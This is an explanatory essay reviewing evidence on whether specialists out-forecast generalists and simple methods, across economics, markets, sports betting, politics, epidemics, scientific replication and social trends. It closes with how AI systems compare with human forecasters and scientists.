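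Even a forecast of no change can be hard to beat a year ahead. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian showed in 2001 that for about 15 years, models based on unemployment had predicted American inflation no better than the assumption that inflation would be the same next year as it was last year. Inflation was unusually steady in those years, which made that assumption more accurate. After the pandemic, inflation was harder to predict by any method.

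Each December, Federal Reserve policymakers project inflation for the next year and estimate it for the year that is ending. The table uses the median figures and treats each year's December estimate as the result, ignoring later revisions.

| Year | Policymakers' projection a year earlier | "No change" | Estimate at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| 2022 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
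| 2023 | 3.1% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 2024 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The policymakers' forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 percentage points, and a forecast of "no change" missed by 1.9. Four years are far too few to show which is better, and the similar averages come from very different errors. Both forecasts missed the surge of 2021. The policymakers then expected inflation to fall a year too early, so "no change" was much more accurate in 2022. They were more accurate in 2023, when inflation fell as they expected. Unlike outside forecasters, they also had the advantage of setting interest rates, which they used to try to make their own projections come true.

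The record on recessions is worse. In 2018 Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. In April of the year before each recession, the average private forecast predicted a recession in only five cases.

This measure is harsh and can make economists look more ignorant than they are. Recessions occurred in roughly one year in ten. An economist who saw warning signs and put the chance at 30% would have tripled the base rate but still forecast slow growth, since that was the most likely result. Averaging many forecasts makes a negative figure even rarer. A fairer test would score economists' stated probabilities of recession, the way meteorologists score theirs for rain. But by the following April many of these recessions had begun or were only months away, and even then economists are typically slow to lower their forecasts.

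Economists' weak long-range record may result from poor feedback or from an economy that nobody could predict. Formulas often beat clinicians, which showed that the clinicians had more to learn, but fitted models have no comparable lead over economists at predicting inflation. This suggests that the economy itself sets much of the limit, but doesn't prove it, because economic models also have few independent cases to learn from, and the relationships they rely on may change.

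### Good valuations, unpredictable prices

Feedback is fast in the stock market. A trader who predicts the next hour's price sees the result in an hour and can try again thousands of times a year.

A financial analyst can use a company's accounts to estimate what its shares are worth. If a firm earns $5 a share and shares in general sell for 20 times earnings, a simple valuation is $100 a share, which the analyst can adjust for growth, competition or research spending. Larrick and Feiler note that analysts tend to agree about such valuations. But an analyst who correctly predicts a few price changes from $100 is unlikely to keep doing so.

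Competition explains the difference. Suppose that a share will be worth either $120 or $80, and a casual observer thinks both are equally likely and so values it at $100. A careful analyst correctly estimates a 60% chance of the higher figure, which makes the share worth $104. If she alone knows this, she can buy at $100 and gain $4 on average. If rival analysts have done the same work, they will bid the price up to $104 before she can buy. She still knows more than the casual observer, but she can no longer profit from it.

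She still needs her knowledge to keep level with other investors, since anyone who sells the share for $100 loses $4 on average. Larrick and Feiler compare this to an arms race, like the one among football teams' scouts. The price moves in response to news that nobody has yet, and that news remains unpredictable.

Competition among investors should make the reward for finding information first small and hard to keep, but it cannot remove that reward everywhere. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already contained all available information, nobody would have a reason to pay for research, and then the information would never get into prices.

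The claim that analysts are good at valuation also has a weakness. The simple rule takes the market's ratio of prices to earnings as given, so it shows only whether a share is priced like other shares. If the whole market is too high, every valuation will be too high. Analysts' agreement is not independent evidence of accuracy, just as it was not for the life insurance underwriters who learned to match their seniors.

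### Beating the spread

Sports betting avoids this problem because a match has a final score. In American football, a bookmaker who thinks one team is better sets a *point spread*, such as seven points. A bet on the favourite wins only if that team wins by more than seven. According to Larrick and Feiler, experts can set spreads that correspond well to the actual margins over many games, but they cannot accurately predict which teams will beat the spread.

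A point spread can be right on average but far from the result of a single game. The final margin typically differs from the spread by about ten points because of injuries, fumbles and lucky bounces. The spread already reflects what experts know about the teams, so those accidents make up most of what is left to predict.

A small advantage in sports betting is hard to find, and the usual terms make it worthless. A bettor risks $110 to win $100, so they must be right 52.4% of the time to break even. Someone who is right 51% of the time has some skill but loses an average of $2.90 a bet. Even a bettor who is right 54% of the time would need about 600 bets to show convincingly that it wasn't luck, which is more than two seasons of betting on every regular-season National Football League game. About one in 40 people who picked by coin toss would do as well over that many bets.

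A sports expert who cannot beat the point spread should still predict the margin of victory much better than a novice who guesses it, so we can infer almost nothing about how much the expert knows from a failure to beat the spread.

### Which factor does the work?

Point spreads in sports betting come closest to isolating the effect of competition on accuracy. An expert can predict how much a team will win by, or whether it will do better than everyone expects. The expert's knowledge, the game and the time horizon are the same for both questions, and the result arrives the same evening. But the second question removes the easy part of the task by design, because it excludes what everyone already expects. The comparison therefore shows that competition has built the experts' shared knowledge into the spread, but leaves open whether anyone learns something new from betting on sport.

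Traders' beliefs affect the price of gas but not the temperature. Suppose a meteorologist who works for an energy trader has to forecast both. She may predict correctly that next week will be cold, which increases demand for gas. But if rival traders have seen similar forecasts, the price has already risen.

Comparing daily weather forecasts made one day and seven days ahead comes close to isolating the effect of the forecast horizon, because forecasters get a result every day in both cases. Comparing economic forecasts this way doesn't isolate that effect, because a longer horizon also means fewer results and more time for policy to change the outcome.

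The effect of feedback is the hardest of the three to isolate. Stock traders and amateur bridge players show that fast results are not enough to make forecasts accurate, but none of these cases shows how much worse weather forecasters would be without fast results. Measuring that would require comparing two groups of forecasters with the same training and computer guidance, where only one group learned whether it had rained.

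## Do specialists out-predict generalists on politics and epidemics?

Political forecasts are hard to check because the outcome can take years, and by then few people remember exactly what was predicted. Philip Tetlock spent almost two decades collecting political forecasts that he could score. On average, the experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) narrowly beat chance and did worse than simple extrapolation, but those averages don't show whether specialists forecast better than other well-informed people.

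Participants in the study reported in *Expert Political Judgment* rated each question's three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. The ratings had to total 10, so ratings of 2, 3 and 5 meant probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. Some accounts put the total at more than 82,000 forecasts instead of about 28,000, probably because they count each of the three probabilities separately.

### Specialists and "dilettantes"

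Tetlock asked people to forecast events in countries inside and outside their specialty. He called those forecasting outside it "dilettantes", a term that has proved confusing. Even technicalities and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence on forecasters and experts, remembered Tetlock's book as showing that top generalists matched experts. When they checked, they found that the dilettantes were experts too, with doctorates in something else. A typical comparison would be between a Russia specialist and a Latin America specialist, both forecasting Russian politics.

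Specialists and generalists did about equally well, according to the investment research firm CXO Advisory, and both did better than undergraduates. Everyone gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, but the specialists did this more. They also overpredicted rare events more than the generalists did. One possible reason is that someone who knows a country well can think of more ways for its government to fall.

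Overpredicting change can offset the accuracy that specialists gain from their knowledge. Suppose that 10% of governments in a certain position fall within a year. Always forecasting 10% gives a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A specialist whose forecasts average 30% adds at least 0.04 to her score through poor calibration (the 20-point difference squared). To match the base-rate forecast, she has to cut more than 40% from that 0.09 by distinguishing the governments that will fall from those that will survive. The tie between specialists and dilettantes therefore doesn't prove that the specialists' knowledge was useless. They may have known more about which governments were in danger, but lost that advantage by exaggerating the danger to all of them.

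Philip Tetlock called overconfidence the major finding of the study behind his book in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). The statistician Nate Silver reports that about 15% of the events the experts considered impossible happened, and about 25% of those they considered certain did not. Tetlock and three colleagues later complained in *Long range subjective probability* that reviewers keen to expose false expertise had often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

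Style of thought affected accuracy more than credentials did. A doctorate, long experience or access to classified information made little difference, but foxes, who draw on many ideas, forecast better than hedgehogs, who rely on one. Foxes also did slightly better inside their specialty than outside it, while hedgehogs did worse. The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs with extreme views who made long-range predictions about their own subject.

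Averaging the forecasting scores of hedgehogs and foxes makes specialised knowledge look irrelevant, when it may have improved some people's forecasts and worsened others'. Tetlock's explanation is that hedgehogs use extra facts to defend a theory, so knowing more makes them more confident in it. This fits the results, but researchers can't randomly assign people to be foxes, so the foxes may also have differed from the hedgehogs in other ways that affected their accuracy.

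### One year ahead and five years ahead

Kahneman and Klein took the experts' failure as a sign that long-range political forecasting is impossible. A few years later, Tetlock helped run a project whose volunteers forecast politics with obvious skill.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, held a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to hundreds of questions about world affairs, such as whether talks with North Korea would resume by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, it was between 35% and 72% more accurate than the other four teams. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*,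 credit its success to training in methods such as using base rates, to teamwork, and to a formula that gave proven forecasters more weight. Each year the project gave the top 2% of its forecasters the title "superforecaster".

Luck cannot explain the best volunteers' results. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of 990 forecasters in successive seasons of the tournament. Accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the next, whereas pure luck would give a correlation near zero. The accuracy measure gave more weight to people who answered more questions, so some of the correlation may reflect steady effort.

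Much of the disagreement with Kahneman and Klein disappears once we compare how far ahead the forecasts looked. Tetlock's earlier study used questions about one, three or five years ahead. The tournament's questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Tetlock's original experts also did best on the one-year questions, and their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years. People could have real skill at forecasting politics over the next six months and almost none over the next five years.

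On short-term questions, forecasters can also improve their accuracy by adjusting for the time left, a skill that has little to do with politics. Suppose a leader has a 33% chance of losing office within a year, with the same risk every month. If the leader is still in office after six months, the chance of losing office before the deadline is about 18%, and with one month left it is about 3%. A forecaster who keeps lowering the number as time passes will score better than an expert who says 33% in January and never updates it. Karvetski and colleagues found that forecasters who wrote about how much time was left tended to be more accurate.

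The two projects differed in more than their horizons. Tetlock's original experts answered anonymously and had little reason to revisit their forecasts. The tournament's volunteers saw their scores and could update their forecasts as often as they liked, and some received training or worked in teams. The fall in accuracy within the original study is better evidence for the effect of the horizon, because the same kind of people answered the same kind of question.

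In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts to forecast slow political changes up to 25 years ahead, and the last of those forecasts came due in 2022. In *Long range subjective probability*, he and his colleagues report that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster for borders than for weapons as the forecast period lengthened.

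It makes sense that specialists have an advantage in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in borders. A country that wants a bomb needs years of work and large facilities, and a specialist knows which governments have started. Borders often change because a state collapses or loses a war, and there may be no sign of this decades ahead. Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1988, so the specialists' advantage depends on a handful of cases, but it is still enough to show that the claim "long-range political forecasting is impossible" is too strong.

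### Did amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known claim about the tournament is that its top amateurs outperformed intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read secret reports. The columnist David Ignatius published it in the *Washington Post* in November 2013. Many people have since repeated it as proof that good generalists beat experts.

The usual source is an unpublished 2015 analysis by IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and his colleagues. It covered 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and its final figure was 34.7%. Fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his column, so he must have relied on early or different figures.

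The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network. Participants bought and sold shares in events using points instead of money. If a share that is worth 1 point when an event happens trades at 0.6 points, the market's estimate of the event's probability is about 60%. Samotin and colleagues report that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the market before its funding ended in 2020. Stastny and Lehner (2018) report in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* that only several hundred took part regularly.

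The Good Judgment Project's volunteers mostly stated their probabilities directly. A formula called "All Surveys Logit" combined recent forecasts from selected people, giving more weight to those with better records, greater expertise and certain scores on psychological tests, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. That last step can improve accuracy substantially without anyone learning anything new. Suppose a crowd's average forecast is 70% for a set of events, 85% of which happen. The expected Brier score is 0.15. Squaring the odds turns 70% into about 84%, which improves the score to about 0.13.

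Goldstein and his colleagues also tested other ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts. The table combines results from the review by technicalities and colleagues with one result from *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), which two of the same authors wrote.

| How the project combined its forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Tuned formula | 34.7% better |
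| Prediction market | About 10% better, but not statistically significant |
| Plain average | Notably worse |

The same volunteers could therefore beat the analysts, roughly match them or lose to them, depending on how their forecasts were combined. The fairest comparison is between the volunteers' market and the analysts' market, where the gap is small and could be due to chance. AI Impacts quotes a remark that the project beat the analysts' market by 25% or 30%, about the same as the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market. If both margins are right, the two markets were about equally accurate.

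Picking the best of 20 formulas afterwards could also have exaggerated the project's lead, since one may do well by luck. But Goldstein and his colleagues replied that several other methods came within 2% of the best one. The tuning is a much bigger reason for the gap.

The claim that *superforecasters* won by 30% also misidentifies who made the forecasts. The 2022 review originally credited the winning method to superforecasters, as had an earlier article by members of the Good Judgment Project. A reader pointed out that the formula drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. In March 2022 the reviewers decided to make the text more precise, and the company Good Judgment confirmed that Goldstein's analysis had no separate group of superforecasters.

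In their reply to the review, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler compare superforecasters with the analysts indirectly. Superforecasters had their own prediction market in the tournament's fourth year, and it was about as accurate as the tuned formula on the same questions, with no significant difference between them. The formula had beaten the analysts a year earlier, so a market of superforecasters would probably have beaten them too. The argument is reasonable, but it combines results from different years and questions. It also compares people chosen for their excellent records with analysts who volunteered, so a fair contest would restrict the analysts' market to its own top 2%.

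The analysts may not have been forecasting in their own fields. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, pointed out in a comment on the review that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Analysts could choose their questions, but some may have treated the market as a break from their usual subject. If so, even a large gap in accuracy would be weak evidence about the value of knowing a country well.

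The market's users also differed from other analysts in that they had volunteered and were comfortable with numbers, as Mandel notes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019). These differences probably helped them. Stastny and Lehner had found the market more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports, but the reports rarely stated probabilities, so people were asked to read the reports and estimate the probabilities. Mandel found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of five readers' own forecasts and the accuracy of the probabilities they took from the reports. The readers may have been supplying their own opinions, in which case the test partly measured their accuracy instead of the reports'.

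Secret information can also be decisive. American intelligence agencies rated the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as notable in December 2021 and later as very high. The Institute for Progress article contrasts this with Metaculus, a public forecasting website, where forecasters did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. This is one case, chosen because the agencies were right, but it shows how the broken-leg argument can apply to politics, where someone with good enough private information should out-predict a generalist who doesn't have it.

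### Signs of expertise in written forecasts

Comparing people within one tournament avoids the problem of different formulas. Many of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers explained their forecasts in writing, and Karvetski and colleagues used an AI model to score 55,463 of these explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning. One was advanced domain or technical expertise relevant to the question, which the researchers expected to correlate with greater accuracy.

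Displays of domain expertise had almost no relationship with accuracy once the other patterns and the length of the explanation were accounted for. For a forecaster's overall accuracy, matching the probability to the stated reasons had a weight of 0.054, oversimplifying had a weight of −0.043, and domain expertise had a weight of 0.000. For single forecasts, domain expertise had a weight of −0.001.

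Knowledge could still have helped the forecasters in ways captured by other variables in the model. For instance, experts may be better at reasoning concretely about a situation, and concrete reasoning was associated with accuracy. Half of the explanations were also 35 words or fewer, which left little room to show expertise. The result is therefore stronger evidence that sounding like an expert adds little to accuracy than that expertise itself adds little.

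### COVID-19 and other epidemics

Specialists in infectious disease have some advantages over political experts. Their theories about how diseases spread are well tested, and during an outbreak they may receive new figures every day. But early in an epidemic, a small error in the estimated growth rate can produce a large error in the forecast. In 30 days, 100 cases become about 102,000 if they double every three days, but about 18,000 if they double every four. People also change their behaviour when they hear an alarming forecast, which can make it wrong.

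In April 2020, near the peak of the first wave of COVID-19, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople for *How well did "experts" and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). Everyone predicted four quantities for the end of the year, including British deaths and infections. For each, they gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value.

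| | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of UK deaths (official figure 75,346) | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| Share of 75% ranges that contained the answer | 44% | 12% |

The experts were more accurate overall than the laypeople, even the most numerate quarter of them. In predicting deaths, the difference was small compared with both groups' errors. The experts were much more clearly ahead in judging how uncertain to be, but they were still badly overconfident. Fewer than half of their ranges contained the answer, when three-quarters should have.

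Forecasting for December was difficult partly because it required predicting what the government would do, how long the public would comply and whether there would be a second wave. Epidemiologists are experts on only some of these things. A forecast of the following week's hospital admissions would have been a better test of what they know.

Laypeople are also easy to outpredict. Practised forecasters were much harder to beat in a project by the forecasting company Hypermind and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Over 15 months, 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases, with 217 possible answers in all. The 3% advantage for generalists comes from this project, which provided the only crowd-against-crowd comparison that technicalities and colleagues found. It would lower a Brier score of 0.200 only to 0.194.

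The Institute for Progress article reports that people with both health expertise and forecasting experience did best, and treats this as evidence that training experts to forecast would make them better than experts or forecasters alone. That may be true, but experts who already forecast as a hobby may differ from their colleagues in other ways. All the experts in the project had volunteered to forecast, so the average health professional might have done worse.

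Other comparisons from the pandemic are less balanced. Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting American cases and deaths, and one anonymous user was among the first to warn about the virus. But among thousands of users, somebody will nearly always have given an early warning, and the warning is useful only if people can tell at the time whom to believe.

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Nikos Bosse and colleagues, 2022) tested the combined forecasts of researchers and volunteers against a combination of epidemiological models. Two weeks ahead, the human forecasts had 11% less error than the models for cases but 26% more for deaths.

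A likely reason is that most of the people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected, so a model can use recent case counts and the usual delay between infection and death. New cases depend more on what people are about to do, and a person who has read that schools will close on Monday has information that a model may lack. Similarly, in weather forecasting, people improved least on the computer's forecasts when the task was routine temperature prediction.

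Models also become less accurate the further ahead they predict. In a US project that collected forecasts from many research groups, errors in predicting deaths were three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. The researchers received new figures every week, so lack of feedback cannot be the main reason. The virus, public behaviour and government policy all had more time to change.

Experts also provide explanations, which accuracy scores don't measure. The superforecaster Michael Story reports that Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, found explanations of how the virus spread more useful during the pandemic than probabilities. A minister deciding whether to close schools needs to know what would happen if they closed and if they stayed open, and a single forecast of total cases doesn't provide that. Experts who explain this well may still be bad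 at forecasting the total.

### Correcting political scientists for pessimism

If specialists know which events are more likely but overestimate the probability of all of them, correcting their forecasts based on their record should help. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, has tried this. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) covers a July 2026 survey of 568 political scientists, who gave probabilities for six possible threats to democracy. In past surveys, harmful events had happened less often than the experts predicted, so the group adjusted the median forecasts to match how often such events had occurred.

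The corrected expert forecast was close to that of Metaculus users on whether two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede after the November 2026 elections (14% and 17%, respectively). They differed more on whether a member of the administration would tell law enforcement to ignore a court order in 2027 or 2028. Metaculus users gave this a 45% chance, while the corrected expert forecast and those of three AI systems were between 11% and 24%.

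Most of these questions had not resolved when Bright Line Watch published its report, so agreement with Metaculus does not show that the forecasts were accurate. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates one AI system's forecasts to 16 June and the Metaculus figures to 11 August, so the Metaculus users had eight more weeks of news than that system.

The correction also assumes that experts are as overly pessimistic now as before. That is reasonable if they always exaggerate, but less so if they were too worried in calmer years and are right to worry now. The correction would then remove a justified warning. This kind of correction works best when conditions are stable, but these questions are about whether political conditions are becoming less stable.

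### AI systems as generalist forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human generalists. Preseen, one of the three systems in the Bright Line Watch comparison, came third among more than 1,200 human and AI entrants in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. In August, all three systems were in the top eight of the summer competition, which had more than 500 entrants. Metaculus found no statistically significant gap between leading AI systems and its professional forecasters in summer 2026.

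Some of the systems' success comes from checking facts that people miss. One Metaculus question was whether a senior military leader on active duty would join an election campaign by the end of 2026. Metaculus users gave this a 7% chance, while Preseen gave it 100% and another system, FutureSearch, 99%. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had already filed to run for Congress, soon enough after leaving active duty to meet the question's conditions. Metaculus then resolved the question as "yes".

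The same habit can cause errors. On four other questions, at least one of the two systems gave a high probability because it judged that a past event had already met the conditions, but Bright Line Watch found the evidence insufficient. The AI systems and Metaculus users agreed much more closely on forecasts for 2027 and 2028, which no past event could settle. The correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.30 for 2025 and 2026.

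In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this being true, but combining different sources has often improved forecasts.

AI systems also make it harder to distinguish generalists from specialists. A human generalist who answers a question about Sudan may have spent an hour reading about the country, but a language model has been trained on a large amount of specialist writing on almost every subject. It may still fail to identify when that knowledge is useful. In an experiment published in May 2026, telling a model which field a data series came from improved its forecasts for only some series.

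## Can scientists predict results in their own fields?

Epidemiologists who forecast the first year of COVID-19 had to guess what governments and the public would do. Experimental results are easier to predict in one respect, because the experimenter fixes the conditions in advance. Researchers also make such predictions, if only implicitly, whenever they decide an experiment is worth running.

### Pressing keys for money

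DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics to predict the results of an experiment with a deliberately dull task. About 10,000 online workers spent ten minutes pressing two keys in turn and scored a point for each pair of presses. The two economists explain on VoxEU, an economics website, that the key difference between the experiment's 18 versions was one paragraph of the instructions, which might offer a cent for every 100 points or a gift to charity.

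The forecasters saw the average scores for three versions: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with one cent per 100 points and 2,175 with ten cents. They then predicted the other 15. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts. A typical expert missed by about 170 points per version, compared with about 270 for a typical online worker. But the experts were no better than the non-experts at ranking the versions from least to most effective.

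These two results are compatible. Suppose three versions produce 1,800, 1,900 and 2,000 points. An online worker who predicts 1,500, 1,600 and 1,700 has the order right but misses by 300 points each time. An economist who predicts 1,900, 1,850 and 1,950 misses by 67 points on average but has the first two in the wrong order. Most people have some idea what would make them work harder, but judging how much harder may take more familiarity with experiments, including knowing how to use the three known scores.

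Among the academics, those with more citations, a higher rank, a more relevant field or experience of similar experiments were no more accurate than the others. DellaVigna and Pope could also use measures such as effort and accuracy on other questions to identify non-experts who forecast better than the experts.

Well-known theories misled some of the academics. A sizeable share wrongly expected a very small payment to reduce effort by undermining people's willingness to work for nothing. But the experts' forecasts were still more accurate than predictions based on earlier studies of similar incentives. The experts evidently knew something that a summary of the literature did not contain, perhaps how this task differed from the ones in those studies.

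### Which findings will hold up?

Scientists have also tried to predict which published findings will replicate, meaning that other researchers get the same result when they repeat the study with new participants. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues set up prediction markets in which researchers traded on 41 psychology replications. Counting a final price above 50% as a prediction of success, the markets were right 71% of the time, while a survey of the traders beforehand was right 58% of the time. But only 39% of the findings replicated, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been right 61% of the time, which is better than the survey and ten percentage points worse than the markets.

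The traders were too optimistic, putting the average chance of replication at about 55%. Economists were also too optimistic in 2016, when traders expected about 75% of 18 laboratory experiments to replicate and 61% did. Researchers did much better with 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, where the market's average forecast was 63% and 62% replicated. Prices also had a correlation of 0.84 with the outcomes, so the traders could tell strong findings from weak ones.

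In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four projects that used prediction markets and surveys of researchers to forecast whether published findings would replicate. Across 103 replications, about half of which succeeded, the markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 71%. This is clear evidence of skill, but the skill may not require much knowledge of the subject. In 2019 Adam Altmejd and colleagues trained a statistical model on basic features of the original studies, such as the number of participants and the size of the effect, and it was right about 70% of the time.

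Laypeople can also predict, to some extent, which studies will replicate. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues gave 233 people with no professional background in social science plain descriptions of 27 studies. Participants were right 59% of the time, or 67% when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. These are individuals' scores, so comparing them with the accuracy of a market, which pools many researchers' forecasts, would overstate the researchers' advantage. Because laypeople did better when told about the evidence, much of that advantage seems to come from knowing how to read statistics, a skill that applies across subjects.

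### A year of social trends

Social scientists had far less success with trends in society. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments held during the pandemic. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists received 39 months of American data and predicted the next 12 months. They could choose among 12 trends, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarisation and several measures of racial and gender bias. A sample of 802 members of the public received the same data.

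The organisers divided each team's average error by the average month-to-month change in the earlier data. A score of 1 meant that the team missed by as much as the trend had typically moved in a month. The scientists' average scores ranged from about 1 to almost 6, depending on the trend. The scientists were significantly more accurate than the public on four trends and no better on the other eight.

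The organisers also tested three simple methods: the historical average, a continued trend and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those in the past. The scientists clearly beat all three on only one of the 12 trends. They did so on five in a second tournament, in which 120 teams forecast the six months from November 2020.

Teams of scientists were more accurate when a member had published on the trend in question, but having such a member explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Differences between the trends explained far more. Stewart similarly found that accuracy varied more between weather forecasting tasks than between forecasters. Trends that had been more volatile tended to be harder to predict.

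About half of the teams also ignored the historical data and relied only on intuition or theory. In the first tournament, their forecasts were no better than the public's. Teams that used the data did better than both groups. Simple statistical models did better than complicated ones, and adding factors such as the course of the pandemic did not significantly help.

The pandemic made this a harsh test. Several trends moved abruptly in mid-2020 and then drifted back towards normal, so the scientists' errors were larger for the first six months than for the last six. More data helped the teams that entered both tournaments. Their average error for November 2020 to April 2021 fell from 2.54 to 1.99 when they forecast those months again. The results may therefore underestimate how well social scientists can forecast in a calm year, although simple methods would probably do better then too.

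### When the familiar answer is wrong

Experts may have more to offer when a problem involves several factors acting together. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 73 scientists and 25 language models to predict which features of an academic paper made it more or less likely to discuss racial inequality, and then to do the same for gender inequality. The 13 features included the paper's field and the estimated share of its authors who were women. Seventeen of the scientists were topic experts, meaning they had published on racial or gender inequality.

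Each contributor picked the five features they thought most important and said whether each made the topic more or less likely. The researchers compared these answers with the strongest patterns that machine learning had found in tens of thousands of papers. An important feature with the right direction earned a fifth of a point, one with the wrong direction lost a fifth, and an unimportant feature earned nothing. Contributors also picked three interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another, from 78 possible pairs of features. The researchers scored these picks in thirds of a point. Random guessing would average zero on both tasks.

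| Task | Topic experts | Other scientists | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features, racial inequality | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Single features, gender inequality | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Interactions, racial inequality | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Interactions, gender inequality | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

Topic experts and other scientists did equally well on single features. The experts did better on both sets of interactions, but only the difference for gender inequality was statistically significant. That difference rests on just 51 picks by 17 experts, whose score of 0.12 means they gave six more right answers than wrong-direction answers. It was also the only significant result among four comparisons, so it justifies little more than testing the idea again.

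Contributors with different expertise made similar mistakes. They tended to assume that authors' race would predict research on race and that authors' gender would predict research on gender. Only 18 of the 98 contributors, counting the models, correctly picked the share of female authors as an important predictor of papers on racial inequality. The interaction they chose most often for racial inequality, between the share of Black authors and publication in a social science journal, was not among the strongest in the data.

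Contributors also expected related factors to reinforce each other. For gender inequality, everyone who picked the combination of female authors and social science journals thought each would strengthen the other's effect, but in the data each weakened it, possibly because social science journals already publish so much on gender that the authors' sex makes less difference there. Topic experts could easily share such assumptions, because familiar explanations come to mind quickly whether or not anyone has checked them.

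### Language models against specialists

Language models have done better than neuroscientists at predicting neuroscience results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 summaries of recent papers, wrote a second version of each with a different result, and asked models and neuroscientists to pick the real one. The models averaged 81.4% and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Answers from the neuroscientists who rated their own expertise highest on a given question were right only 66.2% of the time.

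A follow-up makes this result harder to interpret. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small, old-fashioned models on 20 years of neuroscience papers with every text spelled backwards. The smallest model matched the neuroscientists and the largest beat them. A model can evidently do well by learning which methods and results often appear together in papers. This is a real ability to predict, but choosing between two written results is much easier than working out what an experiment will show.

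Models have also matched groups of experts on social science experiments. In *Can Large Language Models Help Predict Results From a Complex Behavioural Science Study?*, Lippert and colleagues (2024) compared expert and GPT-4 forecasts of the effects in one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The combined forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, and GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 for GPT-4 across 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments, which was at least as accurate as human forecasters.

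Despite the high correlation, a later analysis of much the same experiments found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Similarly, in the key-pressing experiment, ranking the results required less expertise than estimating their size. Models, too, have trouble with interactions. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which simulated participants based on GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions.

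Natural scientists did surprisingly badly when they had to supply the answers themselves. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked specialists about 405 recent results in physics, chemistry and biology, matching each question to someone in the right subfield. Three-quarters of the specialists had doctorates. They were right about 20% of the time, and 15 language models scored between 14% and 26%. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so guessing on those alone would have earned roughly 10% to 13% overall.

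The specialists were much better than the models at judging which results were predictable. Their forecasts were correct about 5% of the time on questions they thought impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they thought most predictable. The models' own ratings of predictability were almost useless, but their forecasts were also more accurate on the questions that the specialists considered predictable. A laboratory could therefore use a specialist to decide when to trust a model's forecast, even if the specialist's own forecasts were no better. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at judging predictability.

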